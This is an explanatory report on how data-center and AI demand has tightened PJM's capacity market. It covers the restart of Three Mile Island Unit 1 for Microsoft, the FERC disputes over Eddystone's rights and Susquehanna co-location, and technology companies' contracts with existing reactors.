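# Nuclear restarts and plant retentions in PJM Interconnection driven by AI demand

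## How PJM pays power plants, and why plants due to close are now wanted

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Utilities and private companies, not PJM, own the power plants, decide when to build or close them, and sell their output in PJM's markets. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and transmission, must approve the rules of those markets.

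Through most of the 2010s the region had more plants than it needed, and owners closed many of the older ones. Demand from data centers, a growing number of which serve artificial intelligence, has since used up the surplus, and plants that owners had closed or planned to close are worth money again. Constellation Energy agreed to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania for Microsoft, and other technology companies have signed long contracts for power from reactors that are already running. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has also ordered fossil-fuel plants such as Eddystone, near Philadelphia, to stay available past their planned retirement.

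### Energy, capacity and the auction

Power plant owners in PJM mainly sell energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, measured in megawatt-hours. Capacity is a promise, measured in megawatts, to be available when the grid runs short. PJM pays for capacity every day of the year, even if it rarely calls on the plant.

The capacity payment exists because some plants run only on a few very hot or very cold days, and energy sales on those days do not cover the cost of keeping them ready all year. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), uses the usual term for this gap, the "missing money" problem. PJM pays each plant for its accredited capacity, which is the part of its full output that PJM expects from that type of plant in the riskiest hours. No type is credited with 100% of its output, and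 a battery that can discharge for eight hours got 70% for the 2027/28 delivery year.

PJM buys capacity in an auction for one delivery year at a time, from June to May. The auction is supposed to take place three years ahead, but earlier delays have cut the lead to two years or less. To decide how much to buy, PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and simulates 40,300 years of weather and breakdowns to find the reserve that would limit shortages to one day in ten years. For 2028/29, PJM found it needed plants totaling 20% more than the forecast peak.

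Each owner then offers its capacity at the lowest price it will accept. PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest and compares them with a demand curve. On the current curve, PJM will pay its maximum price when supply reaches only 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. The point where the offers meet the curve sets the price, and every accepted plant receives it, including those that offered at zero. Because the curve is steep, a small change in forecast demand or supply can change the price a lot.

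Large owners could exploit that steepness by withholding plants, so most existing plants must offer their capacity, and PJM caps their offer prices. The independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, watches for abuse. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 MW of accredited capacity earns 1,000 × $28.92 × 365, or about $10.6 million a year, in capacity payments. At the 2028/29 price of $325, it earns about $119 million a year for the same commitment.

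### How an owner closes a plant

An owner compares a plant's market revenue with its avoidable costs, the yearly spending that would stop if the plant closed. Lahvis and colleagues cite the market monitor's estimate that efficient combined-cycle gas plants had avoidable costs of about $149 per megawatt-day in 2025. The 2024/25 capacity price covered a fifth of that. Energy sales had to cover the rest, but cheap natural gas had also lowered energy prices.

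About 54 GW of PJM's power plants closed between 2011 and 2023, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). That is roughly the capacity of all the plants in New York State. Many were old coal units that faced new pollution rules as well as low prices. Exelon also closed a nuclear plant, the 835 MW Three Mile Island Unit 1, in September 2019 because it was losing money and Pennsylvania had not agreed to subsidize it.

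An owner who plans to retire a plant gives PJM advance notice. PJM's planners then test whether power lines would overload or voltages would drop without the plant. The market monitor separately reviews whether closing it would be an exercise of market power, for instance because the owner would gain more from higher prices at its other plants than it would lose from the closure. PJM cannot forbid a retirement, but if the planners find a problem, it can ask the owner to keep the plant open until new transmission is ready. Customers then pay the plant's costs under a "reliability must-run" arrangement. In recent auctions, PJM has entered some must-run plants at a price of zero and credited their capacity revenue to the customers who pay for them.

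PJM's planners test whether a plant's closure would cause problems on the transmission network. A plant can pass this test and close even while PJM as a whole is running out of capacity. This mattered little when PJM had a surplus.

### From surplus to shortage

PJM's January 2024 load forecast projected growth at three times the historical rate, and later forecasts also show steep growth. Lahvis and colleagues report that the 2026 forecast has the summer peak rising from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036. Data centers account for most of the rise. In *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, Howland (2026) reports PJM's estimate that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. PJM's shortfall report projects that the whole system's summer peak will grow by about 82 GW over 15 years. The two projections have different end dates, so they can't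 be used to calculate data centers' exact share of the growth.

These forecasts are shaky because most data-center demand enters them through requests from local utilities, and developers cancel projects. PJM now requires both a financial commitment and a service, construction or supply commitment before it counts a large new load as firm. It has also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to produce an independent forecast.

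Even so, the auction results changed abruptly. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margins include utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Price times capacity bought | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
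| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The 2027/28 auction, in December 2025, was the first since the system began in 2007 that failed to buy enough capacity to meet the one-in-ten-years standard. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) put the gap at 6,623 MW, which PJM later revised to 6,517 MW. Forecast demand had risen by 5,250 MW since the previous auction, mostly from large new customers. On July 14, PJM (2026) announced a larger gap for the 2028/29 auction of 6,831 MW, roughly eight reactors the size of Three Mile Island Unit 1. PJM says the shortfall means slimmer reserves and more risk, but it still expects to hold a reserve of 14.7%, so blackouts will not necessarily follow.

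The last three prices in the table are all at the price cap. After the jump to $269.92, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with PJM on a temporary cap of roughly $325 and a floor of roughly $175. Utility Dive reported the market monitor's estimate that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more without the cap. The arrangement was due to expire before the 2028/29 auction, but it now covers four auctions. Three have taken place, and PJM has scheduled the fourth, for 2029/30, for December 2026. The small drop from $333.44 to $325 reflects a lower cap rather than relief. The cap is fixed at $256.75 per megawatt of installed capacity, but PJM converts it using the accreditation of a reference gas plant, and the converted cap fell because that accreditation rose.

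A higher price would have brought in hardly any more supply in the short run. When PJM reran the 2028/29 auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 across most of the region. The total bill rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM bought only about 77 MW more. Owners had offered 139,595 MW in the real auction and PJM had accepted 99% of it, so there was almost nothing left to buy. The simulation uses the offers that owners made with the cap in place, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without it. It also leaves out longer-run effects. A low cap can discourage investment or send capacity to neighboring grids that pay more, and PJM believes that both happened to some extent before the 2027/28 auction.

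PJM's other response is an emergency purchase, called the "backstop". Its rules require one only after three auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point below the reserve target. Two have, and in January 2026 PJM's board decided not to wait for a third. PJM's staff proposed buying about 6.8 GW to cover the shortfall in a one-time auction planned for September, and by early August the plan was before FERC. According to Howland, PJM told FERC that the plan's success depends on states shielding their retail customers from the cost.

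### What data centers added to the bill

The market monitor estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each auction without their demand and comparing the outcome with the actual result. Lahvis and colleagues report that in the 2026/27 auction, large new loads raised total payments by 82.1% but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7%. Most of the increase came from a higher price, which every buyer in the auction pays on all of its capacity.

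According to Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, data centers caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in costs from the 2028/29 capacity auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of costs over the last four auctions (Utility Dive, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Much of this money pays for forecast demand. Utility Dive reported that of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction, $6.2 billion was for data centers that had not been built. Bowring wants large new customers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers do not pay for forecasts that turn out wrong.

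The forecasts and the monitor's estimates don't separate AI from other data-center uses, such as ordinary cloud storage and business computing. PJM's shortfall report names generative AI as the driver of the national boom and says data centers already use more than 7% of the region's energy, but it doesn't give AI's share. It also says that more than 90% of data-center load runs around the clock, which suits reactors and other plants that run steadily, but that AI work may be easier to pause or shift than older kinds of computing. PJM wants better evidence from the industry before it relies on that flexibility.

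The monitor's method is sound for a single auction. Adding up the estimates from four auctions is more doubtful, because each estimate assumes that the same plants would have been on offer at lower prices. Several years of lower prices would probably have led more owners to close plants, so the total could be too high. The price cap, however, lowered the actual bills from which the monitor measures, so the recent estimates are lower than they would be in an uncapped market.

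By the monitor's figures, data centers account for only part of the increase. Without the $6.3 billion attributed to them, the 2028/29 total would still be about $10 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024/25. Part of the difference is that the earlier total excluded Dominion's large territory, centered on Virginia, which supplied its own capacity until it rejoined the auction in 2025/26. PJM also changed how it accredits plants that year, after many gas plants failed during a winter storm in 2022. PJM estimates that this and related changes reduced the capacity it counts as supply by about 2,600 MW.

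Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, go much further. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide what to buy and estimate that errors in it cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and forecasts, so its figure warrants the same caution as any vendor's. But it doesn't necessarily contradict the monitor's figure. A mistake in the reserve calculation costs little when capacity is plentiful but a great deal when it is scarce, so the firm and the monitor could both be largely right about the same bills.

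Plant closures and the slow arrival of replacements have also reduced PJM's spare capacity. PJM's shortfall report says that the region used up its surplus in the switch from coal to gas, on the assumption that demand would stay flat. Critics blame PJM's slow process for connecting new plants. PJM concedes that a plant ready by June 2027 probably had to apply between 2015 and 2021, but argues that, after reforms to the process, the obstacles now lie elsewhere. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or been offered a connection agreement, but many are held up by local permits, equipment or finance. Since 2020, developers of about 24 GW have dropped signed agreements. PJM has an interest in this account, but the number of abandoned projects supports it.

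Slow equipment delivery may be the hardest constraint. PJM reports that gas turbines and the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid used to take 18 months to arrive and now take three to four years, while a very large data center can be ready for power in 12 to 18 months. The 2028/29 auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and uprates (changes that raise an existing plant's output), even though prices were close to the record. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW in the same auction, mainly because plants retired or switched to gas.

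An existing plant already has its turbine and transformers. It usually also holds capacity interconnection rights, which let it feed a set number of megawatts into PJM's grid as capacity. A new project may wait years to get these rights. Keeping an existing plant open avoids most of the delay of building a new one. Reopening a closed plant can also be quicker than building if the machinery is still sound.

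## The restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for Microsoft

Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, has two reactors, each with its own turbine. Unit 2 partly melted down in March 1979 and never ran again. Unit 1 was down for refueling on the day of the accident. It restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when Exelon closed it because it was losing money. Constellation, which took over Exelon's power plants when Exelon split in 2022, is restarting Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

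Two other closed US reactors, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, lie outside PJM. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) described all three plants as restarting in September 2026.

### The contract

Constellation announced the restart in September 2024, together with a 20-year power purchase agreement with Microsoft. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft will buy all of the plant's energy, capacity and clean-energy attributes (the right to claim the power as carbon-free) for its data centers across PJM's Mid-Atlantic and Midwest territory.

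The arrangement is "front-of-the-meter", meaning Crane will send all its output into the public grid. Microsoft's data centers, many of them far from Pennsylvania, will keep drawing power from the same grid, and the contract matches Crane's output to their consumption for accounting purposes. When Crane shuts down to refuel, other plants will supply the data centers.

If Crane averages 90% of its full output over a year, it will produce about 6.6 million MWh (835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9), enough to match a constant demand of about 750 MW. Other customers benefit from this extra supply if Microsoft would have built its data centers in PJM anyway. If the contract brought some of those data centers to the region, their demand cancels part of the gain.

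Neither company has published the contract's price. Its length makes sense because PJM's yearly markets are a poor basis for a large investment. PJM's studies treat 803 MW of Crane's output as capacity, but the capacity price has changed elevenfold in four years, so a company can't easily rely on it when committing to a restart.

### The cost and the federal loan

Constellation estimates that the restart will cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. Spread over 20 years of output at 90% of capacity, that is about $12 per megawatt-hour, excluding interest, fuel, staff and maintenance.

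DOE closed a $1 billion loan for the project in November 2025, covering more than 60% of the cost. Taxpayers lose money only if Constellation fails to repay the loan or if DOE charges too little for the risk. Supporters can argue that the region badly needs the power and that a profitable company with a 20-year customer is about as safe a borrower as DOE will find. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called Crane the "poster child" for the administration's goals of reliable and affordable power.

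The same facts also weaken the case for the loan, since a safe borrower can usually raise money privately. Constellation (2025) reported earnings of $2.97 per share for the third quarter of 2025, less than two weeks before the loan closed. It had announced the restart 14 months before the closing, and by September 2025 it had moved the target date from 2028 to 2027. So the loan probably didn't cause the restart or speed it up, although Constellation may have been counting on federal help when it made its plans.

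The loan lowers Constellation's borrowing costs. Each percentage point off the interest rate saves about $10 million a year on the full $1 billion. Constellation agreed its contract with Microsoft long before the loan, so most of the savings will go to Constellation's shareholders unless the contract passes them on. The public case for the loan therefore depends on the claim that the project needed it, which is hard to believe given that the contract came first.

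### Permission to run the reactor again

After Unit 1 closed, Exelon certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactor safety, that it had permanently shut down the reactor and removed the fuel. Under NRC rules, those certifications ended the owner's authority to run the reactor, even though the license was valid until April 19, 2034.

The NRC has no separate procedure for reversing a closure, so Constellation is using the agency's ordinary procedures. The company has asked for an exemption that would undo the effect of the shutdown certifications. It has also asked for three license amendments to restore the requirements for a running plant, because a closed plant follows a much shorter set.

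The environmental review is complete. The NRC published a draft for comment in June 2026 and, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports, issued a final finding of no significant impact in September. DOE's loan office took part in the review because of its role in the project. The finding means the agencies don't need to prepare a full environmental impact statement, but it does not authorize Constellation to start the reactor.

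Some of the licensing work is also done. The NRC approved a fuel-related license amendment in the second quarter of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Constellation told FERC in March that it expected the NRC approvals it needed to run the plant in early 2027.

Meanwhile, Constellation has to show that the equipment works and that it has qualified people to run it. In September 2025 the company reported that it had completed or nearly completed inspections of the steam generators, the main generator, the emergency diesel generators and the underground piping. The steam generators are especially important because they are large, expensive to replace and central to cooling the reactor. The plant had 500 full-time employees, nearly 80% of the staff it needed. Reactor operators must hold an NRC license, and Constellation planned to begin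 a second operator training class in early 2026.

Constellation said in September 2026 that the work was ahead of the original 2028 target and that Crane would return in 2027. Its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, had earlier said the plant would return in the second half of 2027.

Even if the restart receives every approval, Unit 1's current license will cover only part of the 20-year Microsoft contract, because it ends in April 2034. If the contract begins in late 2027, it will run until late 2047, and Constellation would need a license renewal to deliver about the last 13 years. The company has said it will seek to run the plant until 2054, 80 years after Unit 1 began operating.

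### Why the grid could not take all of Crane's power

Crane sits beside transmission lines that carried Unit 1's output for decades, but Constellation still had to apply to connect it as a new project. In May 2025, PJM chose Crane and 50 other projects for its Reliability Resource Initiative, a one-time program that let projects join a group of studies already under way. PJM estimated that this would save them 14 months.

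The first results came in October 2025. PJM had modeled the grid at summer peak, winter peak and light demand, then added the whole group of new projects and looked for equipment that would be overloaded. It found that Crane contributed to overloads on ten facilities, seven at 500 kilovolts (kV) and three at 230 kV.

PJM assigned some of the repairs to Constellation. The largest is on the 230 kV line between Three Mile Island and the nearby Jackson substation. Constellation has agreed to pay the full cost of roughly $100 million and has signed a contract to start early.

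PJM's regional transmission plan already included other projects, 70 of which PJM listed as "contingent facilities", meaning that Crane cannot have an unconditional right to deliver its full output until all 70 are finished. They include hundreds of miles of new 500 kV and 765 kV lines, some as far away as West Virginia and southern Virginia. Electricity customers will pay for them whether or not Crane reopens.

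The last of these projects are due on December 31, 2030, but they may be late. In an affidavit attached to Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026), Yonas Habtemichael, a transmission manager at the company and a former PJM planner, wrote that more than half of the contingent facilities had already been delayed, 21 of them by at least three years.

Crane could still run in the meantime. Each year PJM would do an "interim deliverability" study to decide whether the plant could supply all, part or none of its energy and capacity in the next delivery year.

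Constellation argues that a reactor is poorly suited to this. Its operator has to order fuel and plan refueling outages well ahead, and can't hire and dismiss hundreds of specialists according to a yearly study. Running for long periods below full power can also increase vibration and wear. These concerns are reasonable, but according to the American Nuclear Society's *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026), Constellation executives had said that the plant could restart in 2027 even if FERC refused to help.

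### How Eddystone's rights could help

Constellation's solution was to use capacity interconnection rights from its Eddystone Units 3 and 4, which burn oil and gas and are about 50 years old. Each can produce 380 MW, and together they hold 760 MW of rights. Constellation had arranged to close them on May 31, 2025, but the day before, DOE issued an emergency order to keep them available.

Under DOE's later orders, the units also "shall not be considered capacity resources". They can run when PJM needs their energy, but they can't sell capacity, so they have no use for their capacity rights. If the units had closed on time, the rights would have lapsed after a year unless Constellation had claimed them for a new project, but the DOE orders kept the rights in effect even though the units weren't using them.

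Rights from Eddystone could help a reactor about 100 miles away because distant plants can load many of the same lines. Power spreads over every available path between a plant and a customer. Before a transfer, PJM calculates how many megawatts each plant adds to an overloaded line. If the new plant adds no more than the old one did, PJM no longer holds the new plant responsible for that overload.

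Habtemichael gives a simplified example with an old plant and a new plant of equal size. Each adds 400 MW to Line A. The old plant also adds 400 MW to Line B, and the new one adds 400 MW to Line C. If the new plant takes over the old plant's rights, it no longer has to wait for a repair to Line A, but it would still have to wait for one to Line C, which the old plant never used.

Constellation compared Crane and Eddystone in this way and found that they had similar effects on several of the overloaded lines. It expects the transfer, combined with updates to PJM's model, to clear all seven 500 kV overloads. That would remove at least 30 of the 70 contingent facilities, including some due at the end of 2030.

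The three 230 kV overloads need other remedies. The $100 million line project should fix one, and Constellation expects a transmission project due in June 2027 to fix another. Constellation had no solution for the third when it filed, though Habtemichael was "very optimistic" that it would find one.

The transfer adds no wires, and I would be careful about calling it a fix for the overloads. Constellation also tested giving up Eddystone's rights without transferring them, and that cleared none of the overloads. So most of the benefit seems to come from PJM's rule about who is responsible for an overload. The rule makes sense when a new plant replaces an old one that closes. But Eddystone is still available, and PJM might want both plants on a very hot day. If the lines could not carry the output of both, PJM's operators would have to limit one of them.

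### The dispute at FERC

Constellation needed FERC's permission because the transfer broke PJM's rules in two ways. An owner normally needs the same market-power review to remove a plant's capacity status as to close the plant. A developer at Crane's stage of the process also can't change its application in the way Constellation proposed. Starting again in the next group of studies would have delayed a connection agreement until at least February 2028.

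Constellation asked for both waivers at once in March 2026 because it did not want to give up Eddystone's capacity status without assurance that Crane could have the rights. Giving up that status might be irreversible and would start a one-year deadline for using the rights.

The market monitor opposed the request, according to Utility Dive. It argued that Constellation was seeking relief from the results of its own business decisions, and that a late change could invalidate earlier studies, shift upgrade costs to other developers and create uncertainty for everyone waiting to connect.

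Constellation had a good answer on costs. Customers already pay for the contingent facilities, and the company had agreed to pay for the other upgrades, including the only one whose cost it would otherwise have shared, a $364,562 piece of equipment. Its answer on market power was also fairly strong, because the monitor had reviewed the Eddystone units when Constellation first planned to close them, and DOE had since barred the units from selling capacity.

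The monitor's concern about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because developers plan around the rules and many would like an exception. PJM (2026) did not oppose the waivers, but it asked FERC to limit any approval to the unusual facts of the case. It also said it had not reviewed Constellation's modeling and that its own studies would determine the outcome.

FERC approved the request on June 1, 2026. It found that the transfer "may reduce or eliminate" the contingent facilities and could let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030, but it did not find that the transfer would achieve either. It also found no harm to third parties and considered the transfer a more efficient use of rights that Eddystone could not use under the DOE orders. I think this was a sensible decision, mainly because the rights were otherwise going unused.

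### What PJM still has to decide

PJM is testing the transfer in the third and final phase of its study, which it expected to finish on December 28, 2026. The study will determine how many of Eddystone's 760 MW of rights carry over to Crane, since rights need not transfer one for one to a new location. It will also determine which overloads remain Crane's responsibility, what Constellation must pay and which contingent facilities still apply. Constellation and PJM would then negotiate a connection agreement, a step estimated to end in late February 2027.

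Even with a favorable result, Crane would not have an unconditional right to deliver power from its first day. PJM's study models the grid expected in 2028, and PJM told FERC that Crane will need an interim study if it starts before June 1 of that year. A restart in 2027 therefore depends on at least one yearly decision about how much power the plant can supply.

It is also unclear how much of Crane's capacity PJM has already counted. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected FERC's approval to let Constellation offer 760 MW from Crane in the 2028/29 auction, but PJM reported only 525 MW from all new plants and uprates. Unless PJM counted the restart in another category, Crane can't have sold all 760 MW, and some of its supply would be in addition to what PJM has bought for that year.

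## Technology companies' contracts for reactors that already run

The Crane restart will return a closed reactor to the grid, but most of the nuclear power that technology companies have bought in PJM comes from reactors that never closed and whose output other customers were already using. The owners say these contracts keep the plants open and pay for upgrades. The evidence that they pay for upgrades is fairly good, but the evidence that the plants would otherwise have closed is much weaker.

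### Two ways to supply a data center

A data center can connect to a reactor's own equipment and take power before it enters the public grid, an arrangement called "behind-the-meter" or co-location. The alternative is a front-of-the-meter contract like Microsoft's for Crane.

Whether a data center connects in front of the meter or is co-located with the reactor matters most for grid charges. Transmission owners in PJM charge for their lines according to how much power customers use when the local zone reaches its yearly peak. A front-of-the-meter data center pays its share of these charges, but a co-located one may pay nothing if PJM and FERC accept that it does not use the grid.

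Whether a data center co-locates with a reactor or connects through the grid matters less for the supply left to others. When a reactor diverts 300 MW to a co-located data center, its owner gives up capacity interconnection rights for roughly that amount, and everyone else has 300 MW less to buy. If the same data center connects through the grid, the supply stays in PJM's market, but PJM must meet 300 MW more demand. Co-location has an advantage here if the data center shuts down whenever its reactor does, because PJM then doesn't need to hold reserves for it.

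### The Susquehanna dispute

Susquehanna, in northeastern Pennsylvania, has two reactors with a combined output of 2,520 MW. Talen Energy owns 90% of the plant. In March 2024 Talen sold Amazon its Cumulus data-center campus, which connects directly to the plant. According to *FERC Blocks PJM Proposal to Expand Amazon Data Center Load*, the price was $650 million, and Amazon planned to expand the campus to 960 MW in steps of 120 MW.

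PJM's agreement with the plant already allowed 300 MW of direct supply, and Talen had given up 148 MW of capacity rights at one reactor as a result. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW, the most PJM thought the plant could divert without upgrades to the surrounding grid. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes the dispute that followed.

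Under the new agreement, the data center was not "network load", which in practice exempted it from transmission charges. Exelon and American Electric Power, which own utilities across PJM, protested that this could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers. For a 480 MW data center running almost constantly, that is about $34 per megawatt-hour.

Talen's subsidiary replied that $140 million was what the local utility, PPL, would have collected from the data center as an ordinary customer, and that there was no cost to shift because PPL had built nothing to serve it. The exemption would indeed not have raised anyone's existing bill. But most of a grid's cost is fixed, so a new customer who contributes to it reduces what the others have to pay. PPL's president, Christine Martin, later made the same point in favor of connecting data centers to the company's lines. If Amazon was going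 to build in the area anyway, the exemption would therefore have denied other customers some savings, though probably no more than $140 million.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the data center used the grid. During an outage at one of the reactors in November 2023, the campus mistakenly drew grid power for several hours. Talen's subsidiary paid for that power and installed equipment to disconnect the data center in any future outage. Constellation, which wanted similar deals at its own plants, argued that a fully isolated data center uses no grid services. PJM told a Maryland hearing that co-located customers still benefit from the grid because their equipment is synchronized with the grid and relies on the services that keep it stable.

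On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the agreement by two votes to one, on a narrower ground that settled neither question. PJM may depart from the terms of its standard connection agreement only if a particular project makes that necessary. The majority found that PJM had copied many of the special terms from its general guidance on co-location and that other companies wanted similar arrangements, so the terms did not reflect anything unique to Susquehanna.

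Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He thought special terms were justified because the arrangement was the first of its kind, and he would have approved it while requiring regular reports from PJM. He also argued that the rejection put reliability and national security at risk, because the country needs data centers to keep its lead in AI. The majority answered that he had given no details of how the order would cause either harm. Commissioner Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, wrote that approval would have set a precedent for later deals, but that he remained open to co-location if better evidence supported it.

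The precedent also worried PJM's market monitor. It warned that if all the region's reactors made such deals, energy and capacity prices would rise as more expensive plants replaced them. Prices would rise, but a boom in grid-connected data centers would have much the same effect. Talen's experts argued that if the data center is coming anyway, its effect on the market price does not depend on where it connects. The monitor's warning applies to demand growth in general, so the grid charges are a better reason to worry about co-location in particular.

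FERC upheld the rejection in April 2025, as the American Nuclear Society's *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025) reports, and Talen's subsidiary appealed to a federal court. While that appeal was pending, Talen Energy (2025) announced a new contract in June 2025 for 1,920 MW through 2042, about three-quarters of the plant's output, with deliveries reaching the full amount by 2032. Talen expected to move the existing direct supply to the grid in spring 2026. Under the new arrangement, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and PPL delivers the power and collects transmission charges. This arrangement does not need FERC's approval, according to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*. FERC restored the plant's 148 MW of capacity rights in 2025.

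Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* puts the contract at $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon took all 1,920 MW every hour of those years, the average price would be $63 per megawatt-hour. Amazon will take less while deliveries build up, so the actual average must be higher.

The rules for co-location remained unsettled, and Constellation had filed a complaint asking FERC to make PJM adopt clear ones. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation pushes FERC for PJM rules on co-located generation*, Constellation accused Exelon of blocking competition for co-located projects by refusing to follow the existing rules. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules on co-located load inadequate and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, with charges based on how much grid supply the customer reserves. This is a sensible answer to the Susquehanna dispute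 because it makes data centers pay if they want the grid as a backup.

### What the later contracts cover

Under most of the largest contracts since then, the reactors continue to supply the grid. In January 2026 Vistra (2026) announced 20-year agreements with Meta covering three plants. Meta is buying all 2,176 MW of existing output from Perry (1,268 MW) and Davis-Besse (908 MW) in Ohio, plus 433 MW that Vistra will add through uprates at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The agreements exclude Beaver Valley's existing 1,872 MW.

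Meta is due to start receiving most of the existing power years before the uprates add more. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* reports that Vistra expected to start supplying Meta from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later. The first of the four uprates, at Perry, is due in 2031, and the last in 2034.

Constellation, which owns the largest share of the reactors in these deals, announced several contracts in 2026. In June Constellation (2026) agreed to sell Walmart 176 MW from its Dresden plant in Illinois, including 30 MW from uprates, so technology companies are not the only buyers. A 20-year contract with Amazon followed, under which Constellation (2026) will add 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Mirza (2026), in *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*, gives that plant's current size as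 1,790 MW, so the increase is about 11%. (Meta's contract for Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois lies outside PJM.)

The biggest deal came in October. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, announced that Google would finance 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, all due before the end of 2032. The contract for the new output lasts 20 years. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, reports that Google also signed a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing PJM plants.

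| Buyer and seller | Existing output (MW) | Uprates (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen | 1,920 | none committed |
| Meta and Vistra | 2,176 | 433 |
| Walmart and Constellation | 146 | 30 |
| Google and Constellation | 2,700 | 890 |

The uprates total 1,543 MW, including the 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs. That is almost twice Crane's capacity but less than a quarter of the shortfall in PJM's 2028/29 auction, and much of it will come online after that delivery year.

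### Whether a contract adds supply

If a company builds a 1,000 MW data center in PJM and buys the entire output of an existing 1,000 MW reactor, the region gains 1,000 MW of demand but no new supply. The reactor was already serving homes and businesses. The company can say that nuclear power matches its consumption, but PJM still has to find about 1,200 MW elsewhere to cover the added demand and the 20% reserve it aims to hold.

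PJM would have been short by the same amount if the company had built the same data center and bought its power from the market, so the contract itself does not cause this gap. The contract gives the buyer a long-term price while other customers stay exposed to auction prices. It makes the shortage worse only if it draws the data center to PJM.

An uprate adds supply. If the owner in this example also adds 100 MW, the gap for everyone else falls from 1,000 MW to 900 MW, before reserves. Similarly, data centers that used all the power in Google's two agreements would add 3,590 MW of demand, while the uprates would add 890 MW of supply. Corio says that other customers will bear none of the cost of the uprates. That may well be true, but those customers still pay more when new demand raises the price of capacity.

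Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, defends using existing plants because it is faster. The American Nuclear Society reported that he told investors in August 2026 that the country would never build a data economy if every data center had to wait for a new power plant. He has a point about the delay, but connecting data centers before new plants are ready uses up reserves, and PJM's reserves are already below its target.

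*Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) describes contracts Constellation now offers that combine an existing reactor with batteries, other generation and demand response (paying customers to use less when the grid is short). These could cover a data center's demand at the hours when PJM most needs capacity, even though batteries produce no energy of their own. The contracts' value will depend on how many of the megawatts are new, because a battery that someone was going to build anyway adds no more to the grid than an existing reactor does.

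### Would the reactors have closed without the contracts?

A contract can also help other customers by keeping a reactor open, to an extent that depends on how likely the reactor was to close. If a 1,000 MW reactor had a 10% chance of closing, a contract that removes the risk saves 100 MW on average, while the data center uses 1,000 MW. The contract would offset all of the new demand only if the reactor had been certain to close without it.

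Stacey Doré, Vistra's chief strategy officer, said that Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley were "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020. Vistra agreed to buy the three plants in 2023, almost three years before it announced the Meta contracts, and presumably meant to keep them running. The risk of closure had therefore mostly passed by the time of the contracts.

In 2022 Congress created a tax credit for existing reactors that runs from 2024 through 2032. Before inflation adjustments, it pays up to $15 per megawatt-hour, shrinks by 80 cents for every dollar a plant receives above $25 per megawatt-hour, and reaches zero at $43.75. A reactor that earns $30 from the market gets another $11 from the credit. Between $25 and $43.75, the credit makes up most of what owners lose when prices fall, at taxpayers' expense.

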